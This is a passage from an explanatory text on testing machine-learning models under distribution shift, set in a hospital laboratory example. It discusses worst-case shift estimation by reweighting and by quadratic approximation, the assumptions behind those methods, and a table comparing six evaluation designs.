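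Reweighting becomes unreliable when a shift would make rare patients much more common. If staff currently test 990 of 1,000 patients with the disease and the shift would have them test half, the ten untested patients have to stand in for 500, and one odd record among them can change the result. Searching for the worst shift is also hard when several mechanisms can change at once. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the shift, which they can estimate without reweighting. The approximation is accurate for small shifts but can give impossible values for large ones, as the last column of the table shows. In their experiment on a model that classifies gender from images, the approximation found more harmful shifts than reweighting did, in far less time, and its accuracy estimates were much more reliable.

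The accuracy of the computed worst case depends on its assumptions. The researchers have to know which mechanisms can change and what each depends on, choose a formula for the change and set its limits. Everything else in the data must stay the same. In the laboratory example, test results must keep the same distribution among tested patients of a given age and disease status. If staff now test people with symptoms that nobody records, a hospital that tests everyone will include healthier people in the tested group, and their results will differ in a way that reweighting the old patients can't show.

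The shifted data also contain only combinations of values that the original data could produce. The method can therefore model a hospital that tests less often, but not a new blood analyser with readings outside the old range or a record system that leaves the heart-rate column empty. Testing on a held-out hospital or across a dated change can reveal failures from such changes that no calculation from the old data would.

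*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* uses similar assumptions during training. Researchers draw a diagram of the mechanisms that may differ in the new environment, such as the one that colours the digits, and the method looks for the classifier with the best guarantee under that diagram. Here too, the guarantee does not cover a mechanism that the diagram wrongly treats as fixed.

### Six tests compared

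The tests differ mainly in who decides what changes between training and testing.

| Test | Who sets the shift | What the score estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nobody, since there is no shift between hospitals | Performance on new patients from the same hospitals | It rewards shortcuts that work in those hospitals, and the same patient can end up on both sides of the split |
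| Held-out hospital | Existing differences between hospitals, and whoever chose the hospital | Performance at that hospital, or average risk over similar hospitals if the team rotates through enough of them | The shortcut may work there too, and a drop may come from harder patients or different labels |
| Dated change | A hospital that changes its practice or records on a known date | Performance after that change in that hospital | Other things may have changed in the same period, and other hospitals may change differently |
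| Known intervention | An experimenter who changes a chosen part of the system | Performance under that intervention | The intervention may have unexpected side effects or differ from the changes that happen in hospitals |
| Designed shift | Researchers who edit or resample the data | How much the model depends on the shortcut they chose | The shift may be unrealistically strong, and it misses shortcuts nobody thought of |
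| Computed worst case | Researchers who state which mechanisms can change and by how much | The highest expected loss over the changes they allow | The limits or the assumed mechanisms may be wrong, and a few rare patients can dominate the estimate |
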